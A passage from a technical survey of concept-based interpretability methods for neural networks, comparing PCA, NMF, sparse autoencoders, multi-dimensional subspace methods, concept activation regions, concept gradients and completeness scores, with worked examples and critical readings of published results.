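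Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be at right angles and lets the values take either sign. No other linear method reconstructs the activations better with the same number of vectors, but the reconstruction can contain negative activations, which a ReLU never outputs. PCA also selects directions of high variation, so it may miss a concept that varies little within a class, such as a dog's head if every photograph in the class "dog" shows one.

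A sparse autoencoder replaces the optimisation problem with a trained encoder network and allows only a few concepts to be active for each input. There may be more concepts than channels.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared PCA, NMF and k-means on the penultimate layer of three image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes. The figures below are for ResNet-50, and the methods ranked in the same order on the other two classifiers.

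| Method | Reconstruction error, relative to the activations | Share of concept values that are zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

Instability is how much the concept vectors differ when they are extracted from different subsets of the images and then matched. NMF comes second in every column, but it still compares well with PCA because its error is only slightly larger and its concepts are much more stable.

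The reconstruction errors are large for all three methods. K-means gives each input one non-zero value, so 95 percent zeros implies about 20 concepts per class. With that many concepts, even PCA leaves an error more than half the size of the activations. The error may do little harm if the later layers don't depend on the missing information. Zhang and colleagues compared ResNet-50's predictions from reconstructed activations with its original predictions, using 5 to 50 concepts per class. They found the same order, with PCA closest to the original predictions, NMF just behind and clustering last.

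The comparison has no figures for sparse autoencoders, and their stability is in doubt. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features.

None of these measures shows whether people can understand the concepts. Zhang and colleagues asked 157 people to match a highlighted part of an image to one of five concepts, each illustrated with example images. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

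| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA on all three, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-v3. Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, those who saw PCA concepts and those who saw NMF concepts both reported 78 percent confidence, although the PCA group was right half as often. Someone who feels sure they understand a set of concepts may therefore be mistaken.

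The CRAFT user study applied a harder test by measuring whether concepts help people predict a network's output on new images. Participants first studied explanations, and their score was their accuracy divided by that of participants who had seen none. When they saw only concepts, without heatmaps, CRAFT scored 1.38 on huskies and wolves, and ACE, an earlier method that clusters image segments, scored 1.15. On fossil leaves, the scores were 1.12 and 1.05. On two species of fox, they were 0.88 and 0.78, so people predicted less accurately with either method than with no explanation. CRAFT and ACE also divide images and rank concepts differently, so CRAFT's higher scores can't be attributed to factorisation alone.

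### Separate directions for reading and writing

All these methods require the concept vectors to reconstruct the activations. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) drops this requirement and gives each concept two vectors. The network adds the encoding direction s to the activations when the concept is present. The decoding direction w extracts the concept's strength from the activations.

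An example with two channels shows why these can differ. Let the activations be

a = α(1, 0) + β(1, 1),

where α is the strength of a concept and β is unrelated variation, such as brightness. The encoding direction is (1, 0). Using it to read the concept gives α + β, which mixes in the brightness. The direction (1, −1) gives exactly α, because it is at right angles to (1, 1). But adding (1, −1) to the activations would change the brightness along with the concept. TCAV overlooks this distinction, since it moves the activations along a reading direction.

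Doumanoglou and colleagues learn the decoding directions by clustering. Each direction and its threshold form a detector that classifies whether an image patch contains the concept. Training rewards detectors that produce clear outputs, separate the patches by a wide margin and assign each patch to few concepts. It penalises detectors that fire almost never or far too often.

The encoding direction then follows from a statistical estimate,

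s = cov(a, w·a) / var(w·a),

which measures how each channel changes as the detector's reading w·a rises. The calculation uses only patches where the detector has found the concept. Otherwise mutually exclusive concepts would distort it, because a patch showing a car is unlikely to show a tree. A further penalty keeps each decoding direction at right angles to the encoding directions of the other concepts.

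The network's own later layers also guide the search. The algorithm shifts the activations until every detector sits exactly at its threshold, runs g on the result, and rewards directions that make the class probabilities as even as possible. This assumes that a network with ambiguous evidence about every concept should give all classes similar probabilities. The assumption is plausible, but it could fail for a network that predicts a default class when the evidence is unclear. EDDP-U allows any shift, while EDDP-C allows only shifts made up of encoding directions.

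On synthetic data with three concepts in eight dimensions, the method recovered every detector and encoding direction almost perfectly. The data followed the linear model that the method assumes, so this experiment tested the algorithm but not that assumption. PCA, NMF and k-means could not have found these directions, because the directions were not at right angles and had negative entries.

The team then applied the method to the last convolutional layer of five image networks. They judged the detectors on photographs in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Precision is the share of a detector's positive answers that match its assigned label. Influence is how strongly the class predictions respond, on average, to pushes along the concept directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares EDDP-U with the older methods, each with seven directions for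 every eight channels. NMF could not be used on EfficientNet because that network's activations can be negative.

| Network | Precision: EDDP-U | NMF | PCA | Influence: EDDP-U | NMF | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet | 0.76 | – | 0.28 | 0.94 | – | 0.95 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| VGG16 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
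| ResNet-50 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The new detectors are usually purer, but on these five networks they found only 18 to 33 percent of the patches that carried their label. NMF and PCA missed even more. The comparison runs NMF on a broad collection of images, whereas ICE and CRAFT apply it to one class at a time, so it does not show that direction pairs would outperform either method when applied that way.

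The method was designed to find concepts that affect predictions, but it found more influential directions than both rivals only on VGG16, where its detectors were no purer than NMF's. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a direction mixing several concepts affects many classes, while a direction for a single concept affects only a few. Since the influence score averages over all classes, a concept that decides one class and has no bearing on the rest would receive a low score. That is a reasonable defence of the directions, but it also means that the score cannot distinguish a specialised concept from an unimportant one.

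### Turning discovered concepts into a classifier

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, use concept discovery to build a post-hoc bottleneck model called PCBM-ReD. They start from CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space, and train a sparse autoencoder on its image vectors. A multimodal language model then describes the images with the highest values for each component. A second language model condenses these descriptions into candidate concepts and scores them, favouring concepts that are visible, help to tell the classes apart and do not describe shortcuts such as the background.

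From the surviving phrases, an algorithm selects concepts one at a time, always adding the one whose text vector most improves the reconstruction of the image vectors. Each image vector then becomes a weighted sum of a few text vectors plus a remainder. PCBM-ReD discards the remainder and trains a linear classifier on the sum, so that the score of a class is

Σⱼ uⱼ(W·cⱼ) + b,

where cⱼ is the text vector of concept j, uⱼ its value in the image, W the classifier's weights for the class and b a constant.

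Across 11 tasks, from common objects to skin tumours and satellite images, PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97 percent accuracy. A linear classifier using the full image vectors averaged 87.38 percent, and LaBo, a bottleneck model whose concepts come from a language model without access to the images, averaged 85.72 percent. PCBM-ReD did slightly better than the linear classifier on birds (84.80 against 84.54 percent) but worse on skin tumours (81.39 against 83.18 percent), where general-purpose language models lack the vocabulary to describe the images precisely. On three of the tasks, accuracy barely rose beyond about 300 concepts.

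These results show that the bottleneck reduces accuracy only a little, but they are weaker evidence about the concepts. Good reconstruction preserves most of the accuracy whatever the vectors mean, as it did with Schmalwasser and colleagues' random concepts. The final concepts are CLIP's vectors for phrases, and the components that the autoencoder discovered serve only to suggest those phrases. Some phrases fit loosely. For example, "an animal with a black-tipped tail" is among the three strongest concepts for both a cockerel and a Tibetan terrier.

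The filter also limits what the method can explain, because it removes the shortcuts that an auditor needs to see to find out whether an existing network recognises huskies by the snow. Removing them makes sense for someone building a better classifier. Gong and colleagues had 39 volunteers rate the explanations for visibility, accuracy and a causal link to the class, and the full method outscored versions without the filter or without access to the images. People rate plausible explanations more highly, however, so a correct explanation may score poorly if the network's real reasons are implausible.

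### Language models

The same procedure works on text once the analyst decides what each row of the matrix represents. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) extends CRAFT's approach to text classifiers by applying NMF to the last layer. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces a vector for each token. For a classifier, each row is usually the vector of a special token that stands for the whole text, while for a model that generates text, each token gets its own row.

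Poché and colleagues work through an example with DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics. They split the network after its sixth and last layer, run 1,000 articles through it and group the special token's activations by predicted topic. For each topic, they extract 20 concepts with semi-NMF, which keeps the concept values non-negative but lets the concept vectors take either sign. Ordinary NMF would not apply directly because transformer activations are often negative.

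They next rank the concepts by the gradient of the topic's score with respect to each concept value. Finally, they give GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, examples associated with each concept and ask it for a label. One of the top concepts for science and technology is about "environmental impacts, species, and conservation initiatives", which is informative. The top labels for sports add little to the topic's name. One is "Consistent references to sports events, players, and results", and others are similar.

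Poché and colleagues also decomposed the sixth layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a model that generates text, using every token in 100 news articles. Five of the first ten labels were variations on names and proper nouns, including "Entity Names" and "Named Entity Indicators". The model may have several distinct concepts for names, or the labels may be too coarse to show how the concepts differ.

A concept can also be easy to extract from a text classifier but have almost no effect on its output. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a small transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. PCA concepts reproduced 85.2 percent of its predictions, but removing one concept changed that figure by only 0.01 points on average. For k-means, the average change was 2.6 points. The paper's own method, HI-Concept, adds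 a training term that favours concepts whose removal changes the prediction. Its concepts reproduced 88.8 percent of the predictions, and removing one changed that figure by 11.1 points. This larger effect is expected because HI-Concept is trained to increase nearly the same quantity. The network may still use a concept whose removal has little effect, because the remaining concepts may duplicate it.

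### Decisions left to the analyst

No method determines the right number of concepts. Adding more never makes the best possible reconstruction worse, so the reconstruction error doesn't indicate when to stop. Zhang and colleagues propose setting a required fidelity and searching for the number of concepts that meets it, but someone still has to choose the required fidelity. The number matters more for NMF than for PCA. Adding an eleventh principal component leaves the first ten unchanged, but running NMF with eleven concepts instead of ten produces a new set of vectors. "Jeans" and "tree trunk" might be separate concepts in one run and part of a larger concept in another.

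The choice of which layer to cut the network after is also open. The sixth layer is the last in DistilBERT but an early one in Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers. CRAFT can decompose an unclear concept again at an earlier layer, but a person has to decide that the concept is unclear.

The sample of inputs limits which concepts can be found. Decomposing only chain-saw images describes how those images vary, but it doesn't by itself show which concepts are specific to chain saws. If 1,000 news articles are divided among four topics, each set of 20 concepts comes from about 250 articles, and a rare but important pattern may not occur often enough to get its own vector. Choosing images by their true label instead of the network's prediction excludes false positives. For example, a sample of real shovels would leave out a photograph in CRAFT of an astronaut on the Moon, which ResNet-50 classified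 as a shovel, apparently because of concepts resembling dirt and ski pants.

The names given to concepts are the least certain part of the result. A label that fits the images with the highest values may not fit the many images where the concept is weaker. Automatic labelling can also accept loose matches. In Doumanoglou and colleagues' evaluation, a detector counted as interpretable if the area it marked and the area people had labelled overlapped by more than 4 percent of their combined area. On ResNet-18, 407 of 512 directions passed, with 269 different names among them. When no name fits a concept, the network, the decomposition or the labelling may be at fault, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established way to tell which.

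## When does one concept need more than one direction?

A network that sorts photographs into tigers, zebras, lions and cows might have a two-channel layer where the species cluster at the corners of a square: tigers near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can cut off any one corner, so later layers can easily tell the species apart. But no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. With equal numbers of each species, the best linear probe for stripes is right about three-quarters of the time, and the direction of a CAV is largely arbitrary. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) use these four species to show that straight boundaries can separate a network's classes without separating a concept that some of those classes share.

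Some concepts in language models lie on a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Projecting the circle onto a single direction flattens it onto a line. On the line through Monday and the centre, for instance, Wednesday and Saturday have the same value.

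The ring of days only needs a second direction. Once a linear probe can read the whole plane, it can pick out any day. On the stripes, a linear probe fails even with both dimensions, because they need a curved boundary.

A concept that occupies several dimensions may be made up of simpler ones. Engels and colleagues call it reducible if it can be rotated and shifted so that it splits into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds could be parts that never occur together. The circle formed by the days of the week is irreducible, since knowing a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to two values.

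### Splitting a class score among subspaces

Vielhaben and colleagues designed multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) to find linear subspaces without labels. Like ICE, MCD takes one vector of activations for each position in the last convolutional layer. Sparse subspace clustering then rebuilds each vector as a weighted sum of as few of the others as possible. A vector in a plane can be rebuilt from just two others in that plane, provided those two point in different directions. The algorithm links each vector to those used to rebuild it and looks for groups in the resulting graph. Two vectors can therefore end up in the same group even if they are far apart, which rarely happens with k-means.

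MCD runs PCA on each group and uses a standard estimate of the group's dimension to set how many components to keep. These components span the concept's subspace. A final subspace, the remainder, contains every direction orthogonal to all the concepts.

Any activation vector a can now be written as

a = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ + a⊥,

where aᵢ lies in the subspace of concept i and a⊥ in the remainder. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two subspaces overlap, but a unique decomposition requires more. Three different lines in one plane meet only at the origin, yet there are infinitely many ways to divide a vector in that plane among them. Each subspace must also be independent of all the others combined.

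After this layer, the network averages the activations over all positions and computes each class score as a weighted sum. If a is now the average, w the weights for one class and b a constant, the score is

w·a + b = w·a₁ + w·a₂ + … + w·aₘ + w·a⊥ + b.

Each concept contributes exactly one term, w·aᵢ, and these terms plus a baseline (here b) add up to the prediction. This property is called attribution completeness. Averaging is also linear, so each term divides further into contributions from individual positions, which MCD displays as one heatmap per concept.

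Suppose a layer has four channels, with a = (2, 5, 3, 1), w = (1, 2, −1, 1) and b = 0. Concept A is the plane of the first two channels. The table shows the contributions for two possible directions of concept B.

| Direction of B | A's contribution | B's contribution | Remainder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 12 | −3 | 1 | 10 |

Both splits are exact, yet B supports the class in one and opposes it in the other. A's contribution doubles although its plane is the same in both. Subspaces chosen at random would also give an exact sum, so exactness does not show whether the network organises its activations in this way.

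The equation also requires every operation after the cut to be linear. It therefore applies to final-layer features but not to intermediate layers, where no fixed w connects the activations to the class score. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest approximating the later layers with a linear function around each input, but the split would then also be approximate.

### Fewer concepts, more directions

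Vielhaben and colleagues measured how much of a class the concepts cover as η = 1 − |w⊥|²/|w|², where w⊥ is the part of the class's weight vector w that lies in the remainder. They counted how many concepts each method needed to reach η = 0.5 on ten ImageNet classes. The last column gives an approximate total, which is the product of the two averages.

| Method | Concepts per class | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions |
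|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 | about 210 |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | about 200 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | about 147 |

PCA needs 30 times as many concepts as MCD, but fewer dimensions in total. Vielhaben and colleagues present MCD's smaller number of concepts as a gain in conciseness. That reduction comes from gathering the information about the class into a handful of groups, not from using less information. The grouping is useful only if each group is meaningful.

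For a photograph of a police van, the five groups seemed to correspond to windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, a building, and tyres. All five raised the score, and the remainder lowered it.

The researchers compared MCD with CAVs only indirectly, by testing it against ACE, which ranks its clusters of image segments by TCAV score. They deleted each method's concepts from the images in order of importance, filled the holes with plausible pixels, and recorded how quickly the network's accuracy fell. Accuracy fell faster with MCD, which suggests that MCD had found regions that mattered more. However, MCD ranked the concepts separately for each image, while ACE had to use one ranking for the whole class, so the test cannot separate the benefit of the finer ranking from the benefit of using subspaces.

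PCA and a variant of MCD that keeps its subspaces at right angles both did poorly, because nearly all the relevance fell on one concept. On a golden retriever, for example, they merged the head and the fur, which unrestricted MCD kept apart. The team concluded that concepts should be free to lie at any angle. But the variant builds its subspaces one at a time, choosing each to cover as much as possible of what is left of w, so the first takes the largest share. This procedure may have concentrated the relevance as much as the right angles did.

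### Choosing subspaces by relevance

MCD finds its subspaces from the activations alone. If the activations vary greatly along a direction that the later layers ignore, MCD may still report it as a concept. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) therefore looks for subspaces that contribute to the prediction.

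They start with an attribution method such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class score backwards through the network and gives each unit a share. Dividing each unit's share by its activation produces a vector c, which describes how the class score responds to the activations a. If the columns of the matrix Uₖ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning subspace k, the relevance of that subspace is

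Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa)·(Uₖᵀc).

Rₖ is large only if both activation and response are present in the subspace. Because the subspaces are at right angles and together fill the whole space, their relevances add up to a·c, the total of the units' shares. This works at intermediate layers, where MCD's exact split cannot be used. However, c depends on the attribution method, so LRP and another method may produce different subspaces for the same network.

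Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the single subspace with the highest average relevance. Ordinary PCA maximises the average of (Uᵀa)·(Uᵀa), and PRCA replaces the second a with c. For example, a layer might have one channel that swings evenly between −10 and 10 without affecting the score, and another that stays between 0 and 2 and raises it. PCA would select the first channel, while PRCA would select the second. The PRCA solution is easy to compute because it consists of the leading eigenvectors of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ.

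Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the activation space into several subspaces, typically four. It ignores negative relevance and favors subspaces that are each highly relevant to some images rather than slightly relevant to all. It also favors spreading relevance evenly among the subspaces, by averaging the square roots of their scores and squaring the result. Scores of 4 and 4 give 4, while scores of 8 and 0 give 2. This guards against one concept taking everything, as happened with MCD's perpendicular variant. There is no direct solution, so the algorithm starts from random subspaces and improves them step by step.

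For the class "basketball", four subspaces at an intermediate layer of the image classifier VGG16 picked out the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

Chormai and colleagues tested DRSA by removing the small image patches most relevant to each subspace, in parallel across subspaces. A lower test score means the class score fell faster. The "activation only" subspaces come from the same algorithm with a in place of c.

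| Network and attribution method | No split | Four random subspaces | Activation only | DRSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, LRP | 5.97 | 4.07 | 3.20 | 2.81 |
| VGG16, Shapley values | 5.54 | 2.96 | 2.76 | 2.52 |
| NFNet, LRP | 3.75 | 3.39 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| ResNet-18 (scenes), LRP | 3.60 | 3.23 | 2.40 | 2.16 |

DRSA is never worse than the alternatives, but much of its advantage comes from splitting the explanation at all. Random subspaces achieve 20 to 85 percent of the total improvement, depending on the table row. On NFNet, using relevance instead of activation makes no difference.

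The test of PRCA supports the idea more strongly. With a single direction on VGG16, PRCA scored 5.36 and PCA scored 7.92, where lower is better. PRCA also did better than the full set of activations, which scored 5.97, apparently because the other directions contain evidence against the class that obscures some of the evidence for it.

None of these tests used CAVs. The nearest equivalent was a set of directions that an earlier method, IBD, had learned from labelled concepts. On the scene classifier, those directions scored 2.57 and DRSA scored 2.16, a difference about as large as the biggest error bar reported for that network.

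### Regions instead of directions

Subspaces do not solve the problem of the stripes, since the square of animals already fills its plane. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the CAV with a concept activation region (CAR), which can have any shape and consist of several pieces. They collect N examples with the concept and N without it, and compare how densely each set surrounds a point a:

ρ(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ κ(a, aᵢ⁺) − (1/N) Σᵢ κ(a, aᵢ⁻).

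Here aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations of examples with and without the concept. The kernel κ is large for nearby points and close to zero for distant ones. ρ is positive near (1, 1), where the tigers dominate, and near (−1, −1), where the zebras do. It is negative at the other two corners. In practice, a support vector classifier draws the boundary, so each new input doesn't have to be compared with every example.

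Crabbé and van der Schaar propose the TCAR score as a counterpart to the TCAV score. It is the fraction of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the concept's region. They tested both scores on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds. With 200 examples that had the concept and 200 that didn't, the curved classifiers recognised concepts more accurately than linear ones, especially in the later layers. They then calculated how closely each score tracked the proportion of each class that people had labelled as having the concept.

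| Network | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV suggested, for example, that yellow wings mattered for American crows. But the comparison favours TCAR by design, because TCAR estimates how often a concept occurs in a class, which is what the human labels record. TCAV measures how the output responds to the concept, and a network may respond strongly to a rare concept or not at all to a common one. TCAR doesn't use the layers after the cut, so two networks with the same h and different g would receive identical scores. The higher correlations show that CARs detect concepts better, but they aren't evidence that CARs explain predictions better.

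Crabbé and van der Schaar also applied their method to a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, trained on most of a dataset of 171,942 patients. A linear classifier identified each patient's cancer grade from the network's activations with 90 to 100 percent accuracy, although the grade was not among the network's inputs. They conclude that the network had rediscovered the grading system, but its inputs included the two Gleason scores that doctors use to calculate the grade. Because the classifier was linear, the result also does not show a need for curved regions.

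### The sensitivity to a curved concept

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep TCAV's question of how the output responds to a concept and drop the requirement that the concept have a fixed direction. They represent the concept as a differentiable function c(a) of the activations. Its gradient ∇c points in the direction in which the concept grows fastest, and this direction can change from one input to the next. The concept gradient of a class score s is

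CG(a) = ∇c · ∇s / ‖∇c‖².

The formula follows from the chain rule. The shortest change in the activations that raises the concept by a small amount ε is ε∇c/‖∇c‖², and the score changes by the dot product of ∇s with that step. The shortest step is a natural choice, but a longer one could raise the concept by the same amount while also changing something unrelated to it, which might affect the score differently.

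In the square of animals, let the concept be stripes, c = a₁a₂, which is positive for tigers and zebras and negative for lions and cows. Suppose the later layers compute the score s = 3a₁a₂. The score then depends only on stripes and rises by 3 for each unit of c.

- At the tigers' corner, (1, 1), the gradients are ∇c = (1, 1) and ∇s = (3, 3), so CG = 6/2 = 3.
- At the zebras' corner, (−1, −1), they are ∇c = (−1, −1) and ∇s = (−3, −3), and again CG = 3.

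A fixed CAV cannot give this answer, because the score's responses at these two corners have opposite signs or are both zero, whatever vector the analyst chooses. If tigers and zebras are equally common, an analyst using TCAV would typically get a score of 0.5 and reject the concept, even though it is the only one that matters.

Bai and colleagues' own two-dimensional example is less demanding. The concepts are c₀ = sin(0.5388x₀) and c₁ = sin(0.9198x₁), and each always increases with its input over the range used, −1.65 to 1.65. The researchers trained a network to compute the output, 0.3633c₀ + 0.2271c₁, and tried to recover the two coefficients. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for the concept gradient and 0.0347 for CAVs at the best layer. The example tests whether a method gets the size of an effect right, which a TCAV score doesn't measure.

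For real networks, Bai and colleagues obtain c by copying the network and retraining its later layers to predict the concepts. They recommend cutting the network at the latest layer from which the concepts can still be predicted with full accuracy, since earlier layers contain redundant information that c and the original network might use differently. Even then, a flexible c could learn a concept that the original network never computes.

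On the bird photographs, each method ranked all 112 attributes by importance for each image, and its score was the share of the attributes labelled as present that appeared in the top 30. On Inception-v3, the concept gradient scored 98 percent and TCAV 73 percent. The gap was at least as large on two other networks. As with TCAR, the labels record which attributes a bird has rather than which ones the network uses.

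Analysing concepts jointly can give very different results from analysing them separately. If y = x₀ + x₁, c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁, the formula above gives both concepts an effect of about 1. A joint calculation, which changes one concept and holds the other fixed, gives −9 for c₀ and 10 for c₁. The −9 is correct because raising c₀ by 1 without changing c₁ means lowering x₁ by 10, so y falls by 9. On the birds, the joint version recalled 31 percent of the attributes present, barely more than the 27 percent expected from a random ranking. Bai and colleagues take this as a reason to analyse each concept separately, since the results then match human judgement better. But it is also legitimate to ask how the network's output changes when one concept changes and the others stay fixed, and the labels can't be used to check the answer.

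### Which subspace belongs to the concept?

When labels are available, there are many ways to estimate a concept's subspace. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) compares five of them.

| Estimator | What spans the subspace |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | the weight vectors of a linear classifier |
| Linear discriminant analysis | directions that separate the classes most, relative to the spread within each class |
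| Centroid PCA | the average activations of the classes |
| Covariance | directions in which the activations vary with the labels |
| LEACE | the covariance directions, found after rescaling the activations to vary equally in all directions |

Training new probes inside and outside each subspace gives four measures. Retention is how well a probe can read the concept inside the subspace, and leakage is how well a probe can read it outside. Purity is how badly a probe reads a different concept inside the subspace. Interference is how much removing the subspace harms the reading of that other concept.

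Naowarat and colleagues looked for subspaces in the language model BERT that encode the gender of people described in short biographies. Logistic regression and LEACE each found a subspace that retained gender as well as the full activations did. Removing LEACE's subspace made gender almost unreadable, but removing the one from logistic regression left much of the gender information in place. Gender therefore has no unique subspace from which it can be read. This affects CAVs directly, because a CAV is also the weight vector of a linear classifier.

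Leakage does not prove that a concept needs more dimensions. LEACE removed almost all the gender information a linear probe could use by erasing a single well-chosen direction.

A speaker's identity, by contrast, seems to need many dimensions. Naowarat and colleagues estimated subspaces for speech sounds and for speakers in HuBERT, a model of speech. LEACE did best overall, while logistic regression and discriminant analysis retained the most but leaked heavily. The best subspaces for speech sounds worked well on new data. But every method failed for speakers when the test included people whose voices had not been used to find the subspace, and LEACE's guarantee of zero leakage no longer held. Estimating the subspace from 1,172 speakers instead of 40 helped only a little. Enlarging it to 700 dimensions helped more, but as it grew, it also contained more information about speech sounds.

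Adding an offset may matter more than adding directions. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on six concepts, including animals, countries and days, in four language models. They pushed a model's activations towards points sampled from each estimated shape and checked whether the resulting text mentioned the concept and covered its full variety. Affine subspaces, whose offset lets them lie away from the origin, did better than single directions or ordinary subspaces. Most of the advantage came from the subspace's location rather than its directions. No method consistently did better than prompting the model.

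### Explaining a subspace to a reader

People find MCD's concepts hard to use. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) gave 41 participants a matching test modelled on Zhang and colleagues', again with five concepts to choose from. Participants were right 31 percent of the time with MCD and 43 percent with ACE, while a single random guess would be right 20 percent of the time. They called half of MCD's concepts recognisable, a slightly higher share than for ACE, but concepts for the same class looked so alike that people could not tell them apart.

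Grobrügge and colleagues' own method, HU-MCD, raised the figure to 70 percent. It cuts images into objects and parts with the Segment Anything Model, which was trained on outlines drawn by people. It passes each segment through the network with the rest of the image masked, clusters the resulting activations and splits the class score as MCD does. HU-MCD was at least as faithful as MCD in tests that deleted or inserted concepts. For the class "tailed frog", it found a concept made up of human hands, the kind of shortcut an auditor would want to know about.

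The drawback is that a separate model now decides where one candidate concept ends and the next begins. If the network responds to a texture that runs across several objects, the segments will break it up. *ConceptScope* (2025), which presents a rival method, similarly reports that HU-MCD finds concepts like "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but struggles with colours, textures and subtypes such as military aircraft.

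Breaking a multi-dimensional concept into single directions can make it harder to recognize. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that sparse autoencoders tend to spread a curved concept over many units. Some units respond to only one stretch of the curve, and others overlap. Someone who examined these units one by one could miss the ring of weekdays or give a fragment of it a misleading name.

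A subspace avoids this fragmentation, but it is harder to summarise. With a single direction, the concept value alone determines how much the concept adds to a final-layer class score. In MCD, whose subspaces have about 44 dimensions, the length of the vector aᵢ measures how strongly a concept is present, but the concept's contribution also depends on the vector's direction. Two vans with equally strong "livery" can have vectors that point in different directions, so that one raises the score for "police van" and the other lowers it. The heatmaps show that the contributions differ and where in the image they arise, but explaining which aspect of the livery causes the difference requires meaningful coordinates within the subspace.

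Such coordinates exist in some cases. For example, the angle around the ring gives the day of the week. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted a curved sheet to a language model's activations on prompts that defined a two-dimensional layout. Moving along each coordinate of the sheet changed a separate aspect of the output. The researchers defined that layout themselves, but Engels and colleagues found the ring of days with an automated search that grouped similar units of a sparse autoencoder.

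## How much of a prediction do the concepts account for?

Any set of concepts adds up to the full class score if the analyst includes a remainder, as MCD does. Researchers measure how much the concepts account for without the remainder in several ways that are easy to confuse.

### Completeness as accuracy

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, asked how accurately one could classify inputs from the concept values alone. Their completeness score is

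η = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing).

A score of 0 means that predictions from the concepts are no more accurate than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they are as accurate as the network's. If a network sorts inputs into two equally common classes with 90 percent accuracy, and predictions from the concepts are 80 percent accurate, η is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.75.

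Yeh and colleagues compute the concept values by comparing each part of an input, such as an image patch or ten consecutive words, with each concept vector. They set values below a threshold to zero, because such values only indicate that the concept is absent. To map the concept values to a prediction, they train only a two-layer network with 500 hidden units, which turns the values into activations. The original network's remaining layers then make the prediction from those activations.

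The score compares these predictions with the true labels rather than with the network's outputs. High completeness therefore does not guarantee high fidelity, since two classifiers that are each right 90 percent of the time can disagree on up to a fifth of the inputs.

Yeh and colleagues also search for concepts that maximise completeness. For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, or about 89 percent accuracy compared with the network's 90 percent. In another test, they used artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the labels. People shown example patches for their method's concepts recognised all five shapes, compared with an average of 3.9 for PCA and 3.0 for ACE. The test was somewhat easier than a real search, because the researchers told every method to look for exactly five concepts.

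### Dividing completeness among the concepts

ConceptSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in the same paper, divides the completeness score among the individual concepts. It borrows Shapley values from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Imagine adding the concepts one at a time and noting how much each addition raises the score. The result depends on the order, so ConceptSHAP averages over all possible orders. For m concepts, this gives concept i the value

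sᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [η(S with i) − η(S)],

where S runs over every set of the other concepts and |S| is the number of concepts in it.

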